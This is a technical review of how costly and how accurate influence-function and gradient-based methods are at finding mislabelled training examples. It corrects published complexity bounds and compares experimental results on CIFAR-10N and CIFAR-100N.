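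Tracing every step takes far more computation than training does. With 50,000 images, batches of 128 and 100 passes through the data, training takes about 39,100 steps. Computing 10,000 validation gradients at each step adds up to 391 million, 78 times as many as training needs. The user would also have to choose the validation examples before training starts.

Garima and colleagues therefore use c saved checkpoints and compute

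$$T(i,j)=\sum_{t=1}^{c}\eta_t\,u_j(\theta_t)^{\top}g_i(\theta_t).$$

A positive score means that the training example lowers the validation loss, so harmful examples have negative scores, the opposite of the sign convention for $I(i,j)$. In the reported experiments, weighting every checkpoint equally worked about as well as weighting by the learning rate.

Pairwise scores take cnvp operations. For aggregated scores, the program sums the validation gradients separately at each checkpoint and takes one dot product per training example, for a total of c(n+v)p operations. The table applies these formulas to the last-layer example, with n = 50,000, v = 10,000 and p = 5,120. The factorised version uses the product form of a linear layer's gradient.

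| Kind of score | Operations | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | $cnvp$ | 2.6 trillion | 7.7 trillion |
| Pairwise, factorised | $cnv(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ | 261 billion | 783 billion |
| Aggregated | $c(n+v)p$ | 307 million | 922 million |

Factorising the gradients doesn't help with aggregated scores, because a sum of validation gradients is no longer the product of two vectors. The program also has to run all 60,000 images through the network once per checkpoint.

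### Using only the last checkpoint

Many users take gradients from the finished model alone, as Chhabra and colleagues do in their comparisons. This takes 1/c of the computation needed for c checkpoints and removes the need to save checkpoints during training.

Garima and colleagues warn that scores computed from the final model alone can be noisy, because gradients are tiny once training has converged. On handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with step-by-step tracing than the last one. On CIFAR-10, different checkpoints revealed different errors. The 30th checkpoint put more mislabelled deer and frogs at the top of the ranking, and the 150th put more mislabelled trucks there. A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cautions that even using a selection of checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

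Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, recommend using scores from the last checkpoint alone instead of adding scores from several. They argue that an example's influence changes during training, so scores from different checkpoints can cancel out. In their experiments on five sets of noisy image labels, removing examples based on the last checkpoint's scores always gave higher test accuracy than using several checkpoints.

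The two results are compatible. Garima and colleagues looked for wrong labels with self-influence, a sum of squared gradient norms, which cannot cancel because none are negative. Yang and colleagues used dot products with validation gradients, and these products can cancel because they can have either sign. Agreement with step-by-step tracing is also a different goal from finding wrong labels. Saving several checkpoints therefore seems more useful for self-influence than for aggregated scores.

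### Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity

With one checkpoint, the learning rate is a constant factor that doesn't affect the ranking, so the aggregated score reduces to $u^{\top}g_i$, where $u$ is the summed validation gradient. Apart from the sign, this is the influence formula with the identity matrix in place of the inverse Hessian.

Yang and colleagues give three reasons why this can work:

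- Deep networks need damping, and heavy damping already makes the inverse close to a multiple of the identity.
- A large dot product means that a training step on the example would also lower the validation loss. This remains true when the loss is not convex.
- Cleaning data often requires only the sign of the influence, which separates helpful examples from harmful ones.

Heavy damping explains why the two kinds of score can agree, but not why either should find wrong labels. The argument from training steps is better because it justifies the dot product without treating it as an approximation to the influence function. It assumes that the validation gradient points in a useful direction, and Yang and colleagues say that the method can fail on a poorly trained model because this assumption may not hold.

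The argument that leaving out the Hessian preserves the sign of the score is weak. Suppose the Hessian has curvatures of 100 and 1 in two directions, the validation gradient is (1, 1) and the training gradient is (1, −0.5). The plain dot product is 0.5, but including the inverse Hessian changes it to 0.01 − 0.5 = −0.49. If the damped Hessian has condition number $\kappa$, the sign is guaranteed to stay the same only when the absolute cosine of the angle between the two gradients exceeds $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$. For the ResNet-18 that Klochkov and Liu measured, with a largest eigenvalue of 270 and damping of 5, that threshold is about 0.96. Most pairs of gradients are probably less aligned than that, although the sign will still be the same for many of them. Yang and colleagues also remove the lowest-scoring 5% of examples in their main experiments, which requires a ranking and not just signs.

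Yang and colleagues support their case with two artificial datasets of points in a plane. On the first, where a straight line can separate the classes, they flipped 10 of 150 labels, and the dot products nearly matched the influence scores. On the second, two interlocking half-moons with 20 of 200 labels flipped, the dot products separated the wrong labels from the correct ones but the influence scores did not. They attribute the difference to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian.

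To improve the scores, they apply random dropout to the parameters of the finished model, usually to make five variants, and average the variants' scores. This ensemble needs no extra training, but every variant needs its own gradients. An ensemble of five takes 5(n+v)p operations. In the last-layer example, that is 1.5 billion operations, plus 300,000 runs of an image through the network. A Hessian-based ensemble would also need a separate solve for each variant.

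It is unclear how much the dropout matters. Yang and colleagues report identical accuracies and standard deviations for dropout rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 on four sets of labels, so changing the rate probably did not change the models.

### What is lost without curvature

Suppose example $i$ has a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in every step of gradient descent near a minimum, with a constant learning rate $\eta$. Each step then shifts the parameters by an additional $-\eta\varepsilon g_i$, and every later step multiplies the existing shift by $I-\eta H$. The total shift is

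$$-\varepsilon\eta\,\big(I+(I-\eta H)+(I-\eta H)^2+\dots\big)g_i,$$

which converges to $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_i$ by the same series that LiSSA uses. The inverse Hessian therefore accounts for the way later training steps undo part of an example's effect. Gradient tracing leaves out these corrections and counts every shift at full size.

With $\eta=0.1$ and 1,000 steps, the total shift that remains after later steps is worth only 10 steps in a direction with curvature 1, but 995 steps in a direction with curvature 0.0001. Tracing counts all 1,000 steps in both cases, so it exaggerates the steep direction about a hundredfold relative to the flat one.

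Steep directions are often shared by many training examples and can obscure what is specific to one example. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-13B on ten kinds of arithmetic problem and tested whether influence scores could identify training problems of the same kind as a test problem. Gradient tracing with the last checkpoint reached an AUC of 0.72, and DataInf reached 0.999, where AUC is the probability that a training problem of the same kind ranks above one of another kind. Because DataInf can remove little more than one direction per layer, the result suggests that a single shared direction obscured most of the difference between kinds.

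Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, found a similar weakness on CIFAR-10. They searched the training set for exact copies of test images, and gradient tracing ranked the copy first in at most 6% of cases. Other images had gradients that pointed in roughly the same direction but were longer. Influence functions with LiSSA found the copy in up to 45% of cases, but in none when LiSSA ran for 10,000 steps.

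Both experiments involve finding similar examples, a task that requires finer distinctions than checking labels. A wrong label often produces a gradient large enough to stand out without correction. In the earlier model of group averages, leaving out the Hessian removed a false alarm but also hid an error in a very small group.

### Outlier gradient analysis

Chhabra and colleagues go further and leave out the validation gradient as well. Their outlier gradient analysis runs as follows:

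1. Train the model on all the data, including the wrong labels.
2. Compute each training example's gradient at the final parameters, usually for the last layer only.
3. Give the gradients to an outlier detector. One option is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a gradient's entries. The others are the L2 norm, which is the gradient's ordinary length, and an isolation forest.
4. Remove a set share of the training examples, starting with the most unusual. The main experiments remove 5%.
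5. Retrain the model on the rest.

The L2 rule gives the same ranking as self-influence with the identity matrix.

The method assumes that most training examples help the model and that the harmful minority have unusual gradients. Chhabra and colleagues argue that the training gradient determines which examples are harmful, because it is the only part of the influence formula that differs between training examples. This is correct, but the gradient's direction matters as well as its size. If $g_i$ gives a harmful score, $-g_i$ gives an equally helpful one, even though both have the same norm.

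They also say that the premise clearly holds for a converged model because training minimises the average loss, but this does not follow. At an exact minimum the training gradients add up to zero, so each example's influence on the total training loss is zero to first order. Whether most examples help on new data has to be tested empirically.

The premise can fail even when there are few errors. Ko and colleagues point out that mislabelled examples can have smaller gradients than correctly labelled ones. This may happen when the network has memorised the wrong labels but is still unsure about some difficult, correctly labelled examples.

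### Many errors and systematic errors

Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with about 40% wrong labels: the worst-label version of CIFAR-10N, the 100-class CIFAR-100N, and 50,000 ImageNet images with 40% of the labels flipped. Test accuracy after retraining rose on all three with each detector. The CIFAR results are limited evidence because at most 5% of the training examples could be removed, which is at most an eighth of the wrong labels. The examples with the most extreme gradients may be harmful even if most mislabelled examples have ordinary gradients.

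The pattern of the errors may matter more than their number. Suppose a network cannot tell individual dog photographs apart and predicts labels for them in the proportions it saw during training. The table gives the length of the error vector. The size of the last-layer gradient is proportional to this length.

| Labels on the dog photographs | Length with correct label | Length with wrong label |
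|---|---|---|
| 40% wrong, spread evenly over nine classes | 0.42 | 1.14 |
| 40% wrong, all "cat" | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 60% wrong, all "cat" | 0.85 | 0.57 |

Scattered errors produce gradients 2.7 times as long as those of correct labels. When all the wrong labels are "cat", the ratio falls to 1.5, and once these errors outnumber the correct labels, the correct labels have the longer gradients and so rank as more suspicious. Errors in a single class can outnumber that class's correct labels while remaining a small minority of the whole dataset.

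An isolation forest has the same difficulty because it looks for sparse regions. If a dataset has ten equal classes and 40% of its labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other classes, each group of correctly labelled images makes up 6% of the data and each combination of true class and wrong label only about 0.4%. If the errors in each class share one wrong label, each group of errors makes up 4% of the data and is hardly more isolated than the correct groups.

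Crowd workers probably confuse some classes more often than others, so CIFAR-10N should contain both random and systematic errors. The ImageNet test used artificial flips. Neither test separately measures how well the method finds systematic errors.

Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose what share of examples to remove, and that the method may be less useful on very clean data. When the test data differ from the training data, they replace the detector with a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region occupied by a set of reference gradients. This restores some of the information that the validation gradient supplies in the influence formula.

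### The cost of each detector

Both norms take about np operations on explicit gradients. For a linear layer, the L1 norm factorises in the same way as the L2 norm:

$$\lVert\delta_ih_i^{\top}\rVert_1=\lVert\delta_i\rVert_1\lVert h_i\rVert_1.$$

The last layer needs only a forward pass, because $\delta_i$ is the error vector and the network's output already contains the probabilities. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label, the absolute entries of the error vector add up to $2(1-q_i)$. The L1 norm of the last-layer gradient, leaving out bias terms, is therefore

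$$2(1-q_i)\,\lVert h_i\rVert_1.$$

Sorting by this number is almost the same as sorting by the model's confidence in the recorded label, a standard baseline for label checking. The only difference is the size of the feature vector $h_i$.

An isolation forest separates examples with random splits and counts how many splits each one needs. According to *RIFT* (2026), which reviews the standard algorithm, each tree starts from a random subsample of $\psi$ examples and grows in this way:

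1. Pick one coordinate at random.
2. Pick a random threshold between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate among the examples at this point in the tree.
3. Send examples below the threshold to one side and the others to the other side.
4. Repeat on each side until every example is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

An unusual example tends to end up alone after few splits. To score all n training examples, the program sends each one down every tree and averages the number of splits on its paths. A shorter average path gives a higher anomaly score.

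Building F trees takes on the order of $F\psi\log\psi$ operations and scoring takes $nF\log\psi$, as *TiWS-iForest* (2021) states in its cost analysis. The usual settings are 100 trees and subsamples of 256, which are also the defaults in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. With a maximum depth of $\log_2 256=8$, the last-layer example gives these counts:

| Calculation | Operations | Last-layer example |
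|---|---|---|
| Norm of explicit gradients | $np$ | 256 million |
| Norm, factorised | $n(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ | 26 million |
| Building the forest | $F\psi\log_2\psi$ | 0.2 million |
| Scoring with the forest | $nF\log_2\psi$ | 40 million |

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the forest's formulas, because each split reads a single coordinate. Scoring one example requires reading at most 800 of its 5,120 gradient entries. The factor of p in the method's overall bound comes from computing and storing the gradients. For a linear layer, the program could avoid computing and storing the full gradients by calculating each entry only when a split needs it, as the product of one entry of $\delta_i$ and one entry of $h_i$.

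Reading so few coordinates can miss the signs of a wrong label. When a dog is labelled "cat", the large gradient entries lie mainly in the weights for those two classes. Those weights make up 20% of the last layer when there are ten classes, but only 2% when there are 100. However, *Isolation Forest* (2008), the paper that introduced the algorithm, reports good results on high-dimensional data with many irrelevant attributes. In experiments by Chhabra and colleagues, varying the number of trees from 25 to 200 made little difference to accuracy after retraining. Subsampling reduces the number of wrong labels in each tree but not their share, so at a 40% error rate, about 100 of a tree's 256 examples are still mislabelled.

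### Random projection

Random projection, which TRAK also uses, multiplies every gradient by the same k-by-p matrix $G$. The entries of $G$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/k. On average $G^{\top}G$ is the identity, so $(Gu)^{\top}(Gg_i)$ equals $u^{\top}g_i$ on average. For normally distributed entries, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2+(u^{\top}g_i)^2}{k}.$$

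With k = 1,000 and nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error is about 3% of the product of the gradients' lengths, which can be larger than their dot product.

A dense projection takes nkp operations for the training gradients, k times as many as the dot products for aggregated scores, so it wastes computation if the user needs only one aggregated ranking. Projection helps when many queries reuse the shortened gradients, or when the full gradients don't fit in memory.

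For linear layers, Garima and colleagues use a much faster version that projects $\delta_i$ and $h_i$ separately to $\sqrt{k}$ dimensions and takes the outer product of the results. This gives k numbers and keeps the dot products unbiased. It takes about $(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})\sqrt{k}+k$ operations per example. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, and k = 1,024, the count falls from 1.1 billion to 67,000.

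One experiment applied this method to the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images, projecting each gradient down to 1,472 numbers. At four bytes per number, the projected gradients take up 7.5 gigabytes for each checkpoint. The full gradients have about 2 million entries each and would need more than 10 terabytes.

Chhabra and colleagues project the last-layer gradients for CIFAR-100N, which have 51,200 entries each. They use a sparse random matrix, in which most entries are zero, to reduce the number of multiplications. Projection may also help an isolation forest, because each new coordinate mixes many old ones and is more likely to contain part of the signal.

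Projection makes less sense before computing a norm, which takes at most np operations. Projection also approximately preserves the L2 norm but not the L1 norm. After a dense projection with normally distributed entries, the L1 norm of the projected vector is close to a constant multiple of the original vector's L2 norm, so the two detectors would give nearly the same ranking.

### Replacing gradients with forward passes

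Ko and colleagues avoid computing most training gradients by swapping the roles of training and validation data. Because the Hessian is symmetric, the influence formula gives training example $i$ the same influence on validation example $j$ as $j$ has on $i$. They can therefore train briefly on the validation set and measure how the loss on each training example changes.

They tested this symmetry by retraining models on three image datasets. For logistic regression, the correlation between the two directions of influence was between 0.97 and 0.998 for single examples. For convolutional networks, the randomness of training hid the effects of single examples, so they compared groups with different shares of wrong labels and found correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. The evidence for ranking single examples with a deep network is therefore indirect.

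Their algorithm has three stages:

1. Starting from the trained model, take a few steps that increase the loss on the validation set.
2. Run every training example forward through both the original and the changed model.
3. Subtract the original loss from the new one to get each example's score.

The steps go uphill because a well-trained model has a small validation gradient, so moving downhill might change the losses too little to compare. Ko and colleagues found that both directions work about equally well.

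For a single step of size $\alpha$, a first-order expansion shows what the score measures:

$$\ell(z_i,\hat\theta+\alpha u)-\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)\approx\alpha\,u^{\top}g_i.$$

This is again the dot product with the identity matrix, computed from a difference in losses instead of an explicit gradient. The algorithm leaves out the Hessian, although the symmetry argument includes it.

With s steps, the method needs sv validation gradients and 2n forward passes. Ko and colleagues found that computing gradients on ViT-B/32, an image-recognition transformer, took up to 10.92 times as long as a forward pass and used 5.36 times as much memory. The table uses this time ratio for every gradient, with n = 50,000 and three uphill steps.

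| Validation examples | Gradients for all examples | Forward-pass method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | time of 551,000 forward passes | time of 116,000 | 79% |
| 10,000 | time of 655,000 forward passes | time of 428,000 | 35% |

The method is therefore most useful with a small validation set. Ko and colleagues note that clean reference sets are usually less than 1% the size of the training set. If the scores use only the last layer, the method saves no computation, because one forward pass already provides that layer's gradient.

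Computing self-influence would also lose the advantage, since each training example would need its own update. In their experiment on wrong labels, Ko and colleagues call the scores self-influence and use the training set in place of the validation set. But their published algorithm updates the model on the whole set at once, so its scores would measure the combined influence of all the training data on each example.

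## Published complexity tables and where they disagree

Chhabra and colleagues list the complexity of DataInf as nvp, while Kwon and colleagues, who introduced the method, list it as np. With 10,000 validation images, these differ by a factor of 10,000. Both are correct because they describe different calculations. Other published entries disagree because they treat different quantities as constant, and a few are wrong.

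The table below puts four published tables into one notation. A model has p parameters in L layers of m parameters each, so p = Lm. For a d-by-r LoRA matrix, m = rd. T is the number of training steps.

| Method | Chhabra and colleagues | Hammoudeh and Lowd, one test example | Kwon and colleagues | *HyperINF* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | $nv^3$ | – | $npm+pm^2$ | $pm+pm^2$ |
| LiSSA | $nvp$ | $np$ | $npm$ | $pm$ |
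| DataInf | $nvp$ | – | $np$ | $p+pm$ |
| EK-FAC | $d_{\text{in}}^2d_{\text{out}}+p^2d_{\text{out}}$ | – | – | – |
| HyperINF | – | – | – | $L(d^3+rd^2)$ |
| Self-influence (LiSSA or DataInf) | $np$ | – | – | – |
| Gradient tracing | $nvp$ | $npT$ | – | – |
| Outlier gradient analysis | $np$ | – | – | – |

### Pairs, sums and single test examples

The nvp entries are right for pairwise scores. But Chhabra and colleagues define their score as a sum over the validation set, so summing the validation gradients first removes the factor of v. Kwon and colleagues average the validation gradients at the start, so their bound for DataInf has no v.

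Summing the gradients changes the main comparison in the table by Chhabra and colleagues, where gradient tracing appears to need v times as many operations as outlier gradient analysis. With summed gradients and one checkpoint, gradient tracing takes (n+v)p operations. In the last-layer example (n = 50,000, v = 10,000 and p = 5,120), that is 20% more than the np operations needed to compute the norms. In their label experiments, Chhabra and colleagues computed influence on the training set itself, so v = n and gradient tracing takes twice as many operations as computing the norms.

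Their self-influence entries are misleading in the opposite direction, because they make self-influence appear to need v times less computation than ordinary influence, although LiSSA needs n solves for it instead of one. The np entry is correct for LiSSA only if sb, the number of examples used per solve, stays constant, and it is lower than DataInf's published formula gives.

Hammoudeh and Lowd give np for influence functions because they count one test example at a time. Their table lists the same bound for the first test example and each later one, since each needs a new solve. Scoring v test examples separately therefore takes nvp, which agrees with Chhabra and colleagues. A summed validation set needs only one solve, so aggregated scores also take order np if v is no larger than n.

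### Checkpoints and training steps

For gradient tracing, Chhabra and colleagues use only the last checkpoint, while Hammoudeh and Lowd's table multiplies the bound by the number of training steps. In the survey's text, Hammoudeh and Lowd derive three bounds for one test example. The last column applies them to the last-layer example, with three checkpoints in the first row and 39,100 training steps (100 passes through the data) in the others.

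| Version of gradient tracing | Bound | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Saved checkpoints | $cnp$ | 0.8 billion |
| Every step, with batches of 128 | $bpT$ | 26 billion |
| Every step, with the whole training set as one batch | $npT$ | 10 trillion |

Only the third bound appears in the survey's table. It is a valid worst case but nearly 400 times too high for ordinary training with batches of 128.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also say that using checkpoints is generally slower in practice than tracing every step. If we count only dot products, this is true only when checkpoints outnumber passes through the data. With three checkpoints and 100 passes, tracing every step takes about 33 times as many dot products as using checkpoints.

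### What counts as a constant

The np bound for influence functions comes from Koh and Liang, whose full count is np + sbp. They recommend making sb proportional to n, which gives the second term the same order as the first, so the bound simplifies to np.

Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, keep the solver visible. Their table lists the cost of Koh and Liang's method for one target example as

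$$nF+sb(F+F'),$$

where $F$ is the cost of a forward or backward computation on one example and $F'$ is the cost of the second backward computation in a Hessian-vector product. With sb = n, the solver accounts for more than half of the total. It can account for much more on deep networks. The step-size rule discussed earlier gives 5.4 million products for a ResNet-18 with light damping, more than four times the 1.28 million images in ImageNet.

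Hammoudeh and Lowd count each training step in retraining as a constant amount of work, though they note that the amount may depend on n or p. Their table therefore lists leave-one-out retraining at nT and influence functions at np. For a ResNet-34 with 21 million parameters and 39,100 training steps, nT is about 540 times smaller than np, as if retraining 50,000 networks took less work than computing one set of influence scores. But a training step on 128 images takes at least 128p operations, and multiplying nT by 128p gives about five million times np.

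Kobayashi and colleagues list retraining as n² instead, because they assume that the compute for one training run is proportional to the number of examples. This leaves out the number of passes through the data and the size of the model. The n² and nT entries describe the same procedure, but neither should be compared directly with a bound that includes the number of parameters.

### LiSSA's quadratic cost

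Kwon and colleagues' table lists a cost of npm for LiSSA and np for DataInf, so LiSSA appears to need m times as many operations. The extra factor of m comes from working with an explicit m-by-m matrix for each layer. LiSSA does not need that matrix, because it can multiply $g_ig_i^{\top}$ by a vector using one dot product and one vector addition.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they give the faster version a complexity of np, with memory proportional to m instead of m². They also state that their experiments used this faster version. The table therefore describes a slower algorithm than the one they compared with DataInf, and neither the speed nor the memory advantage in the table applies to the experiments.

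DataInf still saves some computation. Kwon and colleagues ran LiSSA for ten iterations. If each iteration uses all n gradients, as the linear bound implies, LiSSA takes about 21np operations, including the final dot products, compared with about 4np for DataInf. In the last-layer example, LiSSA takes 5.4 billion operations and DataInf takes 1.1 billion, a ratio of about 5 instead of the 5,120 implied by the table.

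### Bounds without the number of training examples

*HyperINF* repeats LiSSA's quadratic complexity without the footnote's correction, and all its entries omit n, the number of training examples. For a LoRA matrix with d = 1,024 and r = 16, m is 16,384. The first term for exact inversion, m², is then 268 million operations, but forming the matrix to be inverted from 4,500 training examples takes nm², or 1.2 trillion.

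The omission matters most for the paper's own method. The entry for that method, $d^3+rd^2$ for one LoRA matrix, comes to 1.1 billion operations. The full count is about 129 billion, made up of 75 billion to average the training gradients' matrices and 54 billion for 25 steps of Schulz's iteration. The entry leaves out the averaging. It counts the inversion as only $d^3$ because the bound drops constant factors, here the 25 steps and the two matrix multiplications in each step.

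*HyperINF* also reports that its method needs only 6.25% of the computation of the original product. That percentage is the ratio of $rd^2$ to $r^2d^2$, which covers only multiplying a finished inverse by one gradient, not forming or inverting the matrix. The order of multiplication also affects the operation count. The paper's analysis multiplies the inverse by a training gradient, which takes another 75 billion operations for all 4,500 examples. Applying the inverse once to the average validation gradient instead takes 17 million.

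The entry for DataInf combines two incompatible procedures. It lists order m operations per layer for computing the inverse and order m² for multiplying the inverse by a gradient. An explicit inverse has m² entries, so computing it takes at least m² operations. If the program instead leaves the inverse as a formula, the multiplication takes 2nm operations, not m². For the LoRA matrix above, 2nm is 147 million and m² is 268 million, so the table's overestimate is small. It would grow with larger layers and become an underestimate with enough training examples.

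### The entries for exact inversion and EK-FAC

Chhabra and colleagues list the complexity of exact inversion as nv³. This cannot be right, because the Hessian's size depends on the number of parameters, p, not the number of validation examples, v. In the last-layer example, v = 1 would give 50,000 operations, too few even to read the Hessian's 26 million entries. With v = 10,000, the formula would give about 35,000 times the np² + p³ operations the calculation needs. The v may be a misprint for p, but np³ would still be too high, because it corresponds to inverting the Hessian again for every training example.

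Kwon and colleagues' entry for exact inversion is lower than np² + p³ because they ignore the links between layers, and it is correct for the block-diagonal matrix they invert. With L equal layers, building the blocks takes 1/L as many operations as building the full Hessian, and inverting them takes 1/L² as many as inverting the full Hessian. If a ResNet-34 consisted of 34 equal layers, the earlier estimates would fall from 255 days to 7.5 days for building and from 290 years to about three months for inverting.

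The EK-FAC entry contains a different error. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* derives a cost of order $d_{\text{in}}^2d_{\text{out}}+d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}^2$ for applying the inverse once in one layer. Chhabra and colleagues give the second term as $p^2d_{\text{out}}$, where $p$ is the number of model parameters. The original derivation uses a capital $P$ for the layer's outputs, which may explain the mistake. For the last layer of the ResNet-34, the published entry gives 265 million operations, about 100 times the correct 2.7 million. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the published entry is more than 500,000 times too high.

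Even the corrected formula should not be listed in the same column as nvp, because it covers only one solve in one layer and omits the upfront work and the dot products with the training gradients. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* lists these parts separately, but its bound for the passes over the data, $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ times the number of batches, is too low for layers with very unequal widths. In the last-layer example, forming EK-FAC's two small matrices takes about 262,000 operations per image, while $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ is 5,120.

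*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) overstates the computation EK-FAC needs for scoring. It multiplies the number of query-training pairs by the computation for one solve, but EK-FAC needs only one solve per query, followed by a dot product for each pair. In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, a solve takes about 4,100 times as many operations as a dot product.

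### Counting the gradients

The same paper describes EK-FAC as recomputing gradients for each query-training pair. *LoRIF* instead describes it as recomputing the training gradients once for each batch of queries. LoGRA, a projection method, stores shortened versions of the training gradients, according to *LoRIF*. A bound of nvp applies to all three approaches because it covers only the dot products. The number of backward passes, however, ranges from n to more than nv.

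Of the tables compared here, only Kobayashi and colleagues' explicitly includes the gradient computation, through $F$. Omitting it makes a large difference when the scores use only the last layer. Running an image through a ResNet-34 uses each of its 21 million parameters at least once, so 50,000 images require at least a trillion operations, while the $np$ entry for outlier gradient analysis is 256 million.

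### Corrected costs

The derived entries below count operations in the same units as before and assume that the per-example gradients are already available. If they aren't, each checkpoint also needs a pass over the training examples, and over the validation examples if the method uses them. $U$ is the number of upfront operations. The quoted entries are the published bounds in the common notation, each with its original scope.

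| Method and assumptions | Derived: aggregated | Derived: pairwise | Derived: self-influence | Quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse. Full Hessian in memory, factored once; $U=np^2+p^3$ | $U+p^2+(n+v)p$ | $U+vp^2+nvp$ | $U+np^2$ | $nv^3$; $npm+pm^2$; $pm+pm^2$ |
| LiSSA. No stored Hessian; every solve uses $s$ steps of $b$ examples, with $2p$ operations per example for the product with $g_ig_i^{\top}$ | $2sbp+(n+v)p$ | $2vsbp+nvp$ | $2nsbp+np$ | $nvp$; $np$ for one test example; $np$ for self-influence; $npm$; $pm$ |
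| DataInf. Layers of $m$ parameters; no stored inverse except for the second self-influence option | $4np+vp$ | $np+3nvp$ | $n^2p$ or $2npm$ | $nvp$; $np$ for aggregated scores; $np$ for self-influence; $p+pm$ |
| EK-FAC. One layer, one input-output pair per example; $U=n(2d_{\text{in}}^2+2d_{\text{out}}^2+m)+d_{\text{in}}^3+d_{\text{out}}^3$ | $U+2m(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})+(n+v)m$ | $U+2vm(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})+nvm$ | $U+n(d_{\text{in}}^2+d_{\text{out}}^2+m)$ | $d_{\text{in}}^2d_{\text{out}}+p^2d_{\text{out}}$ |
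| HyperINF. One $d$-by-$r$ LoRA matrix, $s$ Schulz steps; $U=nrd^2+2sd^3$ | $U+rd^2+(n+v)rd$ | $U+vrd^2+nvrd$ | $U+nrd^2+nrd$ | $d^3+rd^2$ |
| Gradient tracing. $c$ saved checkpoints, explicit gradients | $c(n+v)p$ | $cnvp$ | $cnp$ | $nvp$ for the last checkpoint; $npT$ for one test example |
| Outlier gradient analysis. Gradient norms at the last checkpoint, no validation data | – | – | $np$ | $np$ |

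## Running time and detection accuracy in experiments with wrong labels

Researchers measure how well a method finds wrong labels in two ways. Some deliberately mislabel training examples, rank the training set by how suspicious each example looks, and report the detection rate or the AUC, which is the chance that a wrong label ranks above a correct one. Others delete the most suspicious examples, retrain the model and report its accuracy on clean test data. This second measure is indirect, because accuracy also depends on how much each deleted example mattered and on the randomness of training. On both measures, methods that use only gradients often did at least as well as methods that took a hundred times as long.

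### Annotators' errors in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-34 for 100 passes through each of the three versions of CIFAR-10N and through CIFAR-100N, where 40.20% of the labels are wrong. With each method, they scored all 50,000 images, removed the 2,500 most suspicious, retrained the model, and averaged the test accuracy over five runs.

The table lists the methods by running time on the majority-vote ("Aggregate") labels. Times on the other two versions of CIFAR-10N were similar. Self-DataInf and Self-LiSSA are self-influence computed with DataInf and LiSSA. The methods in the last three rows use only the model's predicted probabilities and do not appear in the paper's timing table.

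| Method | Aggregate: seconds | Aggregate: accuracy | Random: accuracy | Worst: accuracy | CIFAR-100N: seconds | CIFAR-100N: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 90.87% | 89.17% | 82.27% | – | 57.36% |
| Gradient tracing, last checkpoint | 0.30 | 91.47% | 89.98% | 83.38% | 5.45 | 60.73% |
| Gradient norm, L1 | 0.54 | 91.86% | 90.66% | 84.20% | 10.30 | 60.32% |
| Gradient norm, L2 | 0.55 | 92.21% | 90.25% | 82.99% | 8.99 | 61.40% |
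| Isolation forest | 2.09 | 91.36% | 90.20% | 83.72% | 8.46 | 60.99% |
| DataInf | 3.89 | 91.46% | 90.05% | 83.40% | 15.22 | 60.70% |
| Self-DataInf | 5.29 | 91.41% | 89.81% | 83.15% | 12.10 | 60.56% |
| LiSSA | 23.75 | 91.49% | 90.05% | 83.38% | 115.19 | 60.48% |
| Self-LiSSA | 30.44 | 92.07% | 89.58% | 83.01% | 94.93 | 59.48% |
| Self-confidence | – | 91.38% | 90.09% | 83.65% | – | 60.51% |
| Normalised margin | – | 91.33% | 90.06% | 83.57% | – | 60.94% |
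| Confidence-weighted entropy | – | 91.11% | 90.05% | 83.63% | – | 60.62% |

Every method in the table gave higher test accuracy than training on all the images. On the Aggregate labels, LiSSA took 79 times as long as gradient tracing and was 0.02 percentage points more accurate, a difference of two correct answers on 10,000 test images. The standard deviations between runs range from 0.07 to 0.59 points, so gaps of a few tenths mean little. Self-LiSSA, the slowest method on CIFAR-10N, came second on the Aggregate labels but last on the Random labels and on CIFAR-100N.

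One of the two gradient norms has the highest accuracy in every column, but which one varies. The L2 norm is best on the Aggregate labels and on CIFAR-100N, but it has the lowest accuracy of any method on the Worst labels. A user without a clean test set would not know which norm to pick.

The table has no row for removing 2,500 images at random, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the ranking. On CIFAR-100N, removing 2,500 images by rank leaves at least 17,600 of the 20,100 wrong labels, yet accuracy rises by two to four points.

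Two further methods, TRAK and GEX, ran out of memory on CIFAR-100N, so Chhabra and colleagues report them only for CIFAR-10N. TRAK reached accuracies of 91.73%, 90.07% and 83.52% on the Aggregate, Random and Worst labels. GEX, which averages scores over several models made by training the finished one a little longer, reached 90.67%, 89.13% and 80.30%, which is lower than with no removal.

### Baselines that use only predicted probabilities

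The three prediction baselines require no gradients and come from Cleanlab, a software library for finding label errors. Self-confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. The normalised margin is self-confidence minus the highest probability among the other classes. Confidence-weighted entropy combines self-confidence with the overall uncertainty of the prediction.

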